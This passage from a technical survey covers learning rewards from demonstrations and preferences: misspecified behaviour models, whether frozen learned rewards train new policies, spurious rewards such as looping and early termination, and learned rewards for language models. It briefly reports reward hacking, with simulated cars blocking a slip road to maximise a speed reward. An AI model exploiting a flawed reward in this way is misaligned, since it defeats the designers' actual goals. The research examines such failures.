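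These are again worst-case results, and one bad candidate is enough to break the guarantee. The shop example needs rewards of nearly 200 that almost cancel. If we knew that every reward was between −1 and 1, the wrong discount could change the detour's value by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidates can remove some of the counterexamples, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward. In their 2023 paper, they even presume that a nearly correct discount will lead to similar optimal policies, and the later theorem shows only that this isn't guaranteed.

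Experimental results are less discouraging. According to the long version of Skalse and Abate's work, a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology. It found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that these errors can shrink as the model improves.

### Good predictions with the wrong goal

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argue that a model with the correct goal can fit behaviour worse than one with the wrong goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions with 99% accuracy. A model with the correct goal could reach 100%, but small errors about how she pursues that goal might bring it below 99%.

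Log-likelihood is a less strict test here than accuracy. If the wrong model gives the boring task a 99% chance every day, it scores 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.6 over the 100 days. The model with the right goal scores better if it gives her actual action a probability above about 94.6% each day. At 90%, it scores −10.5, which is worse than the wrong model's score.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that understanding someone's goal should improve many detailed predictions, such as how she studies for an exam. They reply that a more realistic model doesn't always predict better. Their example is language modelling, where models that treated text as a sequence of words outperformed models based on grammatical trees. This example shows that a more realistic model can predict worse, but not how often this happens in reward inference.

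They also simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. One model assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does the work, its estimate of how much she cares rises only to about where it started. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, under which immediate costs weigh so heavily that people put off work they value. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

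A mistake about what the expert knows can have a similar effect. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes she knew it was closed might infer that she enjoys the walk.

Changed conditions can expose some of these errors. If a shortcut to the day-100 goal appears, the person who wanted the goal will take it, while the wrong model predicts more boring work. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model in which Bob values smoking may predict his behaviour well in almost any situation and still be wrong about his values. Steinhardt and Evans mention that it could help to assume that people's choices reflect their values better after they have thought carefully, consulted experts or tried the options.

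### Mistakes that do little harm, and tasks with known rewards

Some errors in the behaviour model leave the learned reward useful. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly wrong about the task's objective. It assumes that she is noisily optimal in every environment for the same reward, which is close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert herself, apart from the usual estimation error. If the analyst is wrong only about the noise level, the learned reward is just rescaled, as in the first two rows of the table of five explanations.

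This guarantee is useful for a competent expert with a small, consistent error. It probably doesn't cover Alice, because a low reward for finishing the task would explain her first eight days but not her ninth. The analysis also excludes perfectly optimal experts, since it relies on some randomness to identify the reward.

Another reply is to learn the behaviour model from tasks where we already know the reward. If we pay an expert for picking B and nothing for A or C, and she then usually picks B, we can reject the theory that she prefers low reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes using such data either to fit a behaviour model that can be applied to new tasks or to train a system that infers reward directly from behaviour.

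This adds information that ordinary demonstrations lack, but it may be hard to use. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues, who learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps in a 2019 study, had significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that people make similar mistakes in the known and unknown tasks. With human experts, somebody has to know the reward already, and a payment is a known reward only if the expert cares mainly about the money.

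## Training a new policy on the learned reward

Very different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, so researchers often judge a learned reward by the behavior of a policy trained on it. Most papers report how well the generator performs at the end of training. A stricter test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from random starting weights, and score that policy under the true reward. Researchers can do this in synthetic tasks, where they know the true reward.

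### Three meanings of "works"

The claim that a learned reward works can be about the co-trained policy, which is the generator at the end of reward learning. It can also be about a relearner, a new policy trained on the frozen reward, either in the original environment or under changed dynamics.

| Which policy does well | What this shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The co-trained policy | The sequence of rewards during training led this policy to good behaviour | The final reward may mislead any other policy |
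| A relearner in the same environment | The final reward can guide a policy from a fresh start | The reward may favour actions that are only useful under these dynamics |
| A relearner under changed dynamics | The reward survives this particular change | Another change, or longer training, may expose an error |

The co-trained policy could learn from earlier rewards as well as the final one. The generator on the slip road may have learned early in training to leave a proper gap, and it keeps merging safely even if later discriminators stop penalising close merges. A new policy trained only on the final reward may never learn to leave a gap. In the earlier three-action example, a new policy trained on a saved reward picked the expert's least favourite action 84% of the time.

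A relearner in the original environment can expose this problem, but not a reward that confuses goals with habits. In the hallway example, the rewards for food and for going left both pass this test. A relearner in the swapped rooms distinguishes them, but it would not expose the reward that fails only when the agent can wait in the hallway.

Poor performance by a policy trained on a learned reward is harder to interpret than good performance. The fault may lie in the reward or in the reinforcement-learning algorithm, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. Researchers can narrow this down by training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget. If that policy also does badly, the experiment provides little evidence about the learned reward.

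### Better generators, worse relearners

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that a learned reward can become worse for training new policies as the policy trained alongside it improves. They studied rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. A labeller picks the better of two short segments of behaviour, and the reward network learns to give that segment a higher total reward. The co-trained policy trains on the current reward and supplies new segments for comparison. It acts as the generator, since it determines which behaviour the reward network learns about.

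The labeller was a program that chose between two segments at random, with odds that depended on their true reward. It chose a segment about 73% of the time when that segment's true reward was one unit higher than the other's. The task was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds.

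McKinney and colleagues varied the generator's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps (about 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round) and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each budget, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five relearners on each, using the generator's algorithm and settings.

Larger budgets raised the generator's true return during reward learning but lowered the relearners' true return. Anyone who chose the budget with the highest generator return would have got the rewards that were worst for training new policies.

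The 50 relearners at each budget share ten rewards, so they are not 50 independent tests of the method. Training several relearners on each reward still helps to distinguish bad rewards from bad luck in relearning, which is not possible with one relearner per reward.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the explanation is coverage, the range of behaviour in the reward network's training data. With 1 million steps, the generator improved slowly, and the comparisons in their example run included bad, mediocre and good running. With 8 million, it soon ran well, so most of the segments came from good running. The reward network then had plenty of data for telling good running from slightly better running, but little about how a robot gets from flailing to running, which a relearner needs because it starts by flailing.

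This fits their data, but it remains a hypothesis. A direct test would add bad and mediocre segments to the high-budget comparisons and check whether the relearners recover.

The budget effect also did not appear in a simpler task, a 10 by 10 grid where the agent started in one corner and earned 10 for reaching another. With longer generator training, the performance of both the generator and the relearners improved and then levelled off. The relearners did slightly better than their generators. By one measure of distance between rewards, the learned reward moved away from the true one after 400,000 steps, but the extra training did not noticeably reduce the relearners' returns.

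McKinney and colleagues suggest that relearners' performance is unlikely to decline gradually in small grids, because the generator tends towards one of two extremes. Either it finds the best policy for the current reward in each round, so a relearner can do no better or worse, or it explores too little and reward learning fails completely. The HalfCheetah result therefore shows that more generator training can harm relearners, but not that it usually does.

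This evidence also comes from preferences and is only indirectly relevant to adversarial learning. A preference dataset keeps its early comparisons, whereas many discriminators train only on the latest generator samples, so coverage could be worse in adversarial learning. Luo and colleagues argue that GAIL's final discriminator, which scored clumsy running higher than skilled running, could mislead a policy that starts from random weights.

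### Spurious rewards in a two-room task

A second task in the same paper shows more clearly how poor coverage leads to failure. McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room from an outside room. The true reward favoured staying inside. Once the generator learned this, it mostly stayed there, so the reward network received little data about the outside room.

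With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than the generators that had trained alongside their rewards, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. An average over all the relearners could look acceptable despite this split. Poor training can't explain the failures, because McKinney and colleagues calculated each relearner's policy directly from the reward instead of training it by trial and error.

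The cause was that the network happened to give very high rewards to a few outside cells, and the generator's data did little to correct these rewards. If such a cell has a higher reward than any cell inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go there and stay.

When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its generator. The generators performed about the same as before, so evaluating only them would have missed the improvement.

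A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the best inside cell has a reward of 1.5, and each network gives each of 200 outside cells without data a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one network, at least one outside cell will almost certainly exceed 1.5. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, and the chance that any outside cell exceeds 1.5 falls to about 8%.

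Averaging only helps if the networks make different errors. If all five learn the same wrong rule from the data, their average will follow that rule too.

### Rewards that succeed because of their sign

Some rewards train good policies almost regardless of what the discriminator has learned, a problem Kostrikov and colleagues described in 2018. A new policy trained on −log(1 − D) would have the same incentive to stay upright as the walking robot described earlier, so its success would not show that the reward contains anything specific to the expert.

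They also give an example in which the same formula leads to the wrong behaviour. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The generator goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the actions for both, so its ideal D is one half. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but a quarter of the generator's, so its D is two thirds. The expert never moves back, so D for that move is 0.

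In natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for moving to the goal and 0 for moving back. With a discount of 0.99, the possible routes earn:

| Route | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.78 |
| One loop, then the goal | 2.44 |
| Looping forever | 34.8 |

The best policy under this frozen reward never reaches the goal, even though the discriminator is ideal and correctly identifies the backward move as one the expert never makes.

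With log D, the backward move would have a reward of minus infinity, and the direct route would be best. But log D also penalises all the other steps, so it can encourage a walking robot to fall over and end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues note that such a built-in preference can produce good results even without any expert trajectories.

AIRL's log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but the agent still often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the generator's clumsy behaviour from the expert's and gives it mostly negative rewards, which the agent can avoid by ending the episode.

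Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a separate state, called an absorbing state, which the agent enters and never leaves. Most implementations implicitly give this state a reward of zero, but theirs has the discriminator learn the reward from the expert's and the generator's samples. If both spend nearly all their time in this state after reaching the goal, D is close to one half and each step there gives a reward of about 0.69. The rewards from entering the state onward total about 69 with a discount of 0.99. Looping once before reaching the goal delays them by two steps and reduces their value by about 1.4, which is more than the reward from the loop, so the direct route becomes the best.

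*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out two drawbacks of this remedy: it turns a task of limited length into an endless one, and it requires researchers to add the extra state to each environment.

To check whether the sign of a learned reward is enough to explain the relearner's score, researchers can train another policy on a constant reward of +1 or −1 per step, whichever matches that sign. If this policy does as well as the relearner, the relearner's score is not evidence of what the discriminator learned.

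### A wrong reward that trained good policies

Michaud and colleagues found a learned reward that was wrong in a more specific way, but policies trained on it still succeeded. Their agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. They trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move, using the true reward as the label. These labels are much more informative than demonstrations, so any mistake is unlikely to come from noisy human data.

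The network learned a shortcut based on the goal block disappearing from the image when the agent covers it. It gave a reward of about 1 when the image contained no goal and about 0 when it contained one. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with artificial images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. When the image contained many goals, the output was strongly negative.

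They then put goals in both corners at once. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, while the true reward was still 1 and 0. Policies trained on the learned reward still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, both here and in the original grid. The learned reward still encouraged the agent to reach a goal, but it did so because the agent then covered the goal and removed it from view.

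This reward would therefore pass relearning tests in its own environment and in an altered one. Michaud and colleagues describe a third environment in which it should fail badly. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the learned reward would encourage the agent to go to it, and the true return would be zero. They did not build this environment, but the prediction follows closely from the rule they had already confirmed.

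They also trained reward networks on two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network's output depended mostly on the score display. In Breakout, where the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, it depended on the ball. The table gives the true returns of policies trained on each reward for 10 million steps.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
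| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier but left the Breakout reward unchanged. Seaquest policies trained on the learned reward improved from 41% to 58% of the performance of policies trained on the true reward, while Breakout policies fell from 39% to 35%. Michaud and colleagues report a single figure for each condition, so small differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that we can't predict a new policy's performance from how much the reward's outputs change.

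### Changing the body or the environment

In the best-known test under changed dynamics, Fu and colleagues (2017) trained AIRL in one environment and then trained new policies on its reward in another. In a small maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during reward learning and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced new policies that reached the goal. The action-dependent rewards favored the old route, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's policy, moved to the new maze without retraining, scored −29.9.

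In the second task, a four-legged robot learned to run. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a different way of moving. They report average scores over five runs:

| What the new robot used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy trained on the state-only reward of the whole-trajectory method | −43.4 |
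| GAIL's old policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

The policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward made the robot turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. An expert with four working legs could not have demonstrated this, so the reward must have contained something more general than the expert's movements. But the policy scored less than half of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. Either the learned reward transferred only in part, or it was harder to learn from than the true reward.

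In standard tests without transfer, Fu and colleagues' action-dependent version of AIRL did better than the state-only version. Its co-trained policies scored 1,238.6 against 1,089.3 on a four-legged robot, and 1,839.8 against 891.9 on HalfCheetah. Anyone choosing between the two by these scores would have picked action-dependent rewards, which failed to transfer. State-only rewards are also at a disadvantage in these tests because they can't directly represent a penalty for effort.

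A learned reward can train a new policy in the original environment but fail in a changed one, as Luo and colleagues (2022) found on HalfCheetah. They tested the average of saved discriminators as a reward, without the other part of their method, which removes information about the dynamics. A new policy could learn from this reward under normal gravity, but learned nothing when gravity varied between episodes.

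With both parts switched on, new policies did about as well under changed gravity as policies trained on the true reward, and they learned faster. Policies trained on rewards from the other adversarial methods, including state-only AIRL, failed to learn in these tests. This doesn't contradict the earlier result on the disabled robot, because the tasks and the changes were different.

### Retraining tests since 2025

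These experiments are three to nine years old, and all used simulated tasks and fairly small networks. They show how relearning can fail, but not how often it fails with current methods. More recent results are mixed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward that leads to bad behaviour. In one task, a reward for high average speed makes self-driving cars block a motorway slip road so that nobody else can merge. The method learns a correction from preferences between the current policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy. It mainly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves the rest unchanged.

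A later study, designed with the failures McKinney and colleagues reported in mind, trained new policies on the repaired rewards using three random seeds. In all three tasks (traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing for diabetes), the new policies were close to optimal after the usual amount of training.

They then let the training run for much longer. Performance stayed about the same in traffic control, improved in the pandemic task, and eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing. They recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies were trained for while the reward was being repaired.

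This is sensible practical advice, but it limits what we can claim about the reward. If a policy gets worse when it optimises a reward more thoroughly, the reward probably favours behaviour that the true reward doesn't, and the shorter run stopped before the policy found it. Training can also become unstable on a good reward, and an equally long run on the true reward would help rule this out. The overall success may also be partly due to the method's starting point, since a reward written by a person already contains much of the right objective.

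When McKinney and colleagues trained the generator for longer, the learned rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the reward fixed and trained the new policy for longer. A reward can fail either test and pass the other.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody et al., 2026) tested relearning on real demonstrations from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. It compared a linear reward, a neural-network reward learned with AIRL, and a similar network designed to also infer each ship's hidden preferences. Nobody knows the true reward of a ship's crew, so the study measured how often new agents trained on each learned reward reached the destinations of held-out voyages.

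Agents arrived in 59.1% of episodes when trained on the AIRL reward and in 59.2% when trained on the reward with hidden preferences. The linear reward did worst on this test. AIRL also predicted the crews' next moves better than the linear reward did, improving held-out likelihood by 50.9% when each ship counted equally.

When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used the rewards to plan complete routes, the order reversed. The linear reward produced the most realistic routes, at 77% of the correct length, while the two neural-network rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. A reward that gives a small positive value to every plausible move could cause such wandering, as in the loop example, though the researchers attribute the problem only to the nonlinear form of the reward. Even if more than half of the new agents arrive, routes this long would waste too much fuel for the reward to be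 useful, so a relearning test can mislead if researchers score only arrivals.

Other recent work has adopted relearning as a standard evaluation. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) trains separate agents on its learned rewards and, in poker, has them play against agents trained on the game's payoff. A win would show that the learned reward is useful for training, but not that it matches the payoff. The learned reward gives feedback more often, so its agents might win only because it is easier to learn from.

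*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns a reward from fixed data without a generator in the loop, so it has no co-trained policy to report. It tests the reward by training new policies in a maze and a simulated kitchen. In two harder tasks, it checks only whether the reward can separate good trajectories from bad ones. This check takes less computation, but it uses trajectories chosen in advance, whereas policy training searches for high-reward behaviour, including behaviour that the reward overvalues. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room task, a reward could rank ordinary trajectories correctly and still lead every new policy to one outside cell.

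### When the policy is all that matters

Someone who needs a policy for only one fixed environment can reasonably use the co-trained policy, if it performs well, and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept that relearning failures may not matter in this case. GAIL was designed for this purpose, and it performed about as well as AIRL in Fu and colleagues' standard tests. Retraining would take more computation and might produce a worse policy.

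McKinney and colleagues object to calling this reward learning because they think the method has learned a policy and the reward only helped train it. They also give practical reasons for wanting a reward that remains useful without its generator, such as training a different network architecture or using a more powerful algorithm later. The disabled robot shows the risk of keeping only the policy, since GAIL's policy was nearly optimal before the robot was disabled but could not move it forward afterward.

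A compromise is to keep both the learned reward and the co-trained policy, and to continue training from that policy when something changes. This avoids the clumsy early behaviour that the final reward may score wrongly, and a KL penalty can keep the new policy close to the old one. This may well be the better engineering choice, but a good result would depend partly on what the old policy had already learned. It would therefore be weaker evidence that the reward is good than success from random weights.

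## One reward, several language models

A new policy for a simulated robot can start from random weights, but a language model with random weights produces gibberish, so researchers start from a pretrained model. To test whether a learned reward works for a new policy, they have to apply it to a different pretrained model, or to the same model at another stage of training.

The demonstrations are texts, such as solutions written by people or replies from a stronger model (the teacher). The generator is the model in training. The discriminator is often a copy of a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. It can score each token (a word or part of a word) or only the finished answer.

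Researchers usually update the generator with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those with an above-average reward. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, their overall level and scale hardly matter. Training depends on how the reward separates the answers this particular model gives to the same prompt.

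### Labels that follow the answer

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar apply the adversarial approach to step-by-step solutions, using a method they call R-AIRL. A discriminator that separates expert from generated solutions could rely on style, one of the source give-aways described earlier, so R-AIRL sorts the solutions mainly by their final answers.

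The positive examples are the expert's solutions and all generated solutions that reach the expert's answer. The negative examples are generated solutions that reach a different answer and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors. In school maths problems, Fanconi and colleagues flip signs, change numbers or swap the final answer with an earlier number. In other subjects, they have ChatGPT-5.2 write plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. Both groups contain the model's writing and text in the expert's style, so style is a much weaker clue to the label.

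With these labels, the discriminator's accuracy is the share of samples that it correctly classifies as positive or negative, whatever their source, so the limit of 1/2 + TV/2 applies to the positive and negative groups. If every generated answer agreed with the expert's, the only new negatives would be the corrupted solutions, and a good discriminator could still recognise many of them. An accuracy near 50% would then suggest that the discriminator can't tell sound reasoning from unsound reasoning, whereas with ordinary source labels it could mean that the generator had imitated the expert successfully.

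Fanconi and colleagues consider a discriminator accuracy near 50% meaningful only if the model also answers more test questions correctly. In some of their runs, the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell, without a lasting improvement at the task. This happened more often when the discriminator scored many tokens per solution.

They tested the relabelling by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions. The last column shows how often a randomly drawn correct solution gets a higher reward than a randomly drawn incorrect one.

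| Labels | Correct answers after training | Gain from selecting by reward | Correct solution scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 31% | 4 points | 62% |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 8 points | 77% |
| Answer agreement and flipped signs | 56% | 18 points | 85% |

Answer agreement greatly improved training. Adding solutions with flipped signs did not change the trained model's score but more than doubled the gain from selection. Comparing the two rewards only by the models trained with them would not have shown this difference.

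The relabelling also changed what the reward measured. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.54 with answer agreement and all the corruptions, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

### Training with the learned reward

The main experiments used three models and three datasets: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's solutions word for word. Their discriminator scored every token, every 15th token, or only the last token.

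The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly in one attempt. The first number is for fine-tuning and the second is for R-AIRL with a reward on the last token.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1 / 85.8 | 66.6 / 80.6 | 76.6 / 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.1 / 48.5 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 53.9 / 55.6 |
| MedReason | 65.4 / 67.1 | 79.5 / 77.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

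Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings. They count the best of the three R-AIRL versions in each setting, which could favour R-AIRL, but the last-token version alone also beats fine-tuning in seven. The version that scores every 15th token does so in six, and the one that scores every token in four.

The improvement is clear only on GSM8K, where it is about 14 to 16 points. The other four gains are at most 2.5 points, even when the best version is chosen for each setting, and the 95% intervals extend about two points either way. Both losses are with Llama3.1-8B, on MMLU-Pro and MedReason, where the other two models improved.

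The version that scored every token could fail badly, reaching only 38.4% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B. Fanconi and colleagues blame errors in the individual token scores, which make the reward noisier. Their version of GRPO averages the token rewards over the whole solution, so it loses much of the detail that token scores are meant to provide.

Training on a reward that checks the final answer against the known solution did better than R-AIRL in all nine settings, by about 1 to 5 points. Fanconi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers on a validation set. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it can hide that a reward becomes misleading later in the run.

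### Choosing among finished answers

A learned reward can also be useful without further training. Fanconi and colleagues had each trained model write 16 solutions per question, picked the one with the highest average reward, and compared it with a random pick. They tested 27 combinations of three models, three datasets and three versions of the reward. Picking by reward raised the score in 26 of them, by 0.1 to 17.4 points, and lowered it by one point in the other. Many of the gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

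The largest gain came from the reward that had produced a poor model when used to train Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Selecting answers with it raised the share that were correct from 38.4% to 55.7%, so the reward could evidently be used to identify many correct solutions. This was still below the 70.1% that fine-tuning achieved with a single attempt.

A transfer test used six rewards, learned with Llama3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B on each of the three datasets, to select among solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset. All 18 combinations of reward and dataset did better than a random pick. A reward learned with Qwen3-4B on medical questions raised the score on school maths by 13.0 points, as much as one learned on school maths. This suggests that the rewards contain something more general than the facts of one subject.

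However, all the solutions came from the same model, so the test varies the reward and the task but not the model that uses the reward. In six of the 18 combinations, the reward's training data also came from the dataset on which it selected solutions. The test involves only selection, whereas training also searches for new high-reward solutions, so it doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B would improve if trained on these rewards.

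The result also depends on which method selection by reward is compared with. With few solutions per question, picking by reward worked best. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, became more effective as the number of solutions grew, and weighting the votes by reward did best overall.

Fanconi and colleagues also used the rewards to find errors. They took correct school maths solutions, changed one operator or number, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the Llama reward on every 15th token, the drop was within seven tokens of the change in 86.1% of cases, 30.1 points above chance. But the discriminator was trained on solutions with similar artificial errors, so the result is weaker evidence that it can locate mistakes models make on their own.

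Wiliński and colleagues found that a discriminator can separate two sources well and still be of little use for selection. Their discriminator scored replies from GPT-5.1, the expert, and from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model. If we draw one reply at random from each source, the expert's scores higher 83% of the time for replies to adults and 91% for replies to children. This probability is the AUC, and 50% is chance.

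They then used the discriminators to pick the best of 16 replies from GPT-OSS-20B. A judge model compared each pick with another of the 16, chosen at random. Excluding ties, the pick won 54.1% of the comparisons for adults, which is within the margin of error of 50%, and 62.7% for children. The discriminators had learned what distinguishes GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B, but picking the best reply requires comparing GPT-OSS-20B's replies with one another. Those replies were also quite similar, which limited the possible gain.

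### Accuracy and reward variance

Selecting one answer depends only on which candidate has the highest reward, but training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this difference for rewards learned from preferences. The results apply to any fixed reward used to train a language model, including a frozen discriminator.

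Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs of answers to a prompt that the learned reward puts in the same order as the true reward. This differs from discriminator accuracy, which depends only on where the answers came from. In the earlier three-action example, the ideal discriminator against the C-light generator ranked the actions in the reverse of the true order, so the accuracy of that reward is 0% by this definition.

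Reward variance measures how much the reward differs among the answers that a model is likely to give:

reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)², over the model's answers to a prompt

The variance of the reward equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn answers. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so two rewards can be compared fairly by variance only if they are on the same scale.

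Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is the training reward's variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The bound holds for improvement on any reward, including the true one. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The constant depends on the required improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network.

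The reason is that language models compute word probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes the gradient small when the reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

A made-up example shows how the variance depends on the model. Suppose a reward correctly ranks three kinds of answer, giving 0.01 to a clear correct answer, 0 to a muddled correct answer and −1 to nonsense. One model writes nonsense 30% of the time, another writes it 0.1% of the time, and both divide the rest equally between clear and muddled answers. The reward variance is about 0.21 for the first model and 0.001 for the second, because the second rarely writes nonsense and the rewards for clear and muddled answers are almost the same. If everything else is equal, the minimum training time is about six times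 longer for the second model, even though the reward ranks every pair correctly for both.

Similarly, a discriminator trained against a weak generator may learn large differences between poor and acceptable answers but only small ones between acceptable and excellent answers. Razin and colleagues did not study this case.

### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues prove two further theorems about the choice of reward. For any starting model, training with some perfectly accurate reward raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and training with some almost completely inaccurate reward raises it quickly.

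The accurate reward correctly ranks the answers that the model is likely to write, but their values are too close together to drive training. The inaccurate reward ranks most answers wrongly but gives a high value to one very good answer. Training quickly makes that answer more likely, provided the model already gives it a reasonable probability.

At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train a model quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate rewards are generally bad for training. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a model that keeps optimising an inaccurate reward can eventually get worse under the true one.

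The other theorem shows that the best reward can depend on the starting model. Suppose two answers are both very good, but one reward gives a high value only to the first and another reward gives a high value only to the second. A model that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward and extremely slowly from the second. The second reward is better for a model that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first. The two models can have the same average true reward at the start, so a difference in which reward is best need not come from one model being more capable.

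These two theorems assume a simplified model that can adjust the probability of each complete answer separately. All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, but real training estimates the gradient from samples. GRPO's rescaling also changes the calculation by enlarging small differences within a group. If a discriminator's errors are larger than the real differences between the answers, rescaling enlarges the errors too.

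For selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice. Squeezing its values closer together doesn't change which answer ranks highest. The same reward can therefore be ideal for choosing the best of several answers but make training very slow.

### Tests with different rewards and models

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward because collecting human judgements would have been expensive. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They built a sixth reward by squeezing the true reward's values together without changing their order. The table shows four of these six rewards and the true reward, all on a common scale.

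| Reward | Reward variance for Pythia | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs with a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

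Across these rewards, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch. For accuracy on Pythia's answers, the correlation was −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Razin and colleagues compared only a few rewards and built one of them to have perfect accuracy and low variance, which partly explains the negative correlation. They note that the relationship can differ with other rewards.

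The first column also shows that the source of the training examples matters. For Pythia, the reward trained on Pythia's own answers had twice the variance of the reward trained on UltraFeedback's. If the same holds for discriminators, a reward learned against one generator may separate that generator's answers better than it separates another model's.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. With each one, they trained several Pythia and Llama models, the largest of which had about 3 billion parameters. No reward model was best for every language model. The least accurate reward model was the one whose rewards had the highest variance for all the starting models. Training on it raised its own reward the most but did not produce the highest true reward.

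This test is more relevant to reuse than the 18 transfer combinations, because it trains several models on the same fixed rewards. However, those rewards came from preference data rather than an adversarial loop.

### A frozen reward and a changing model

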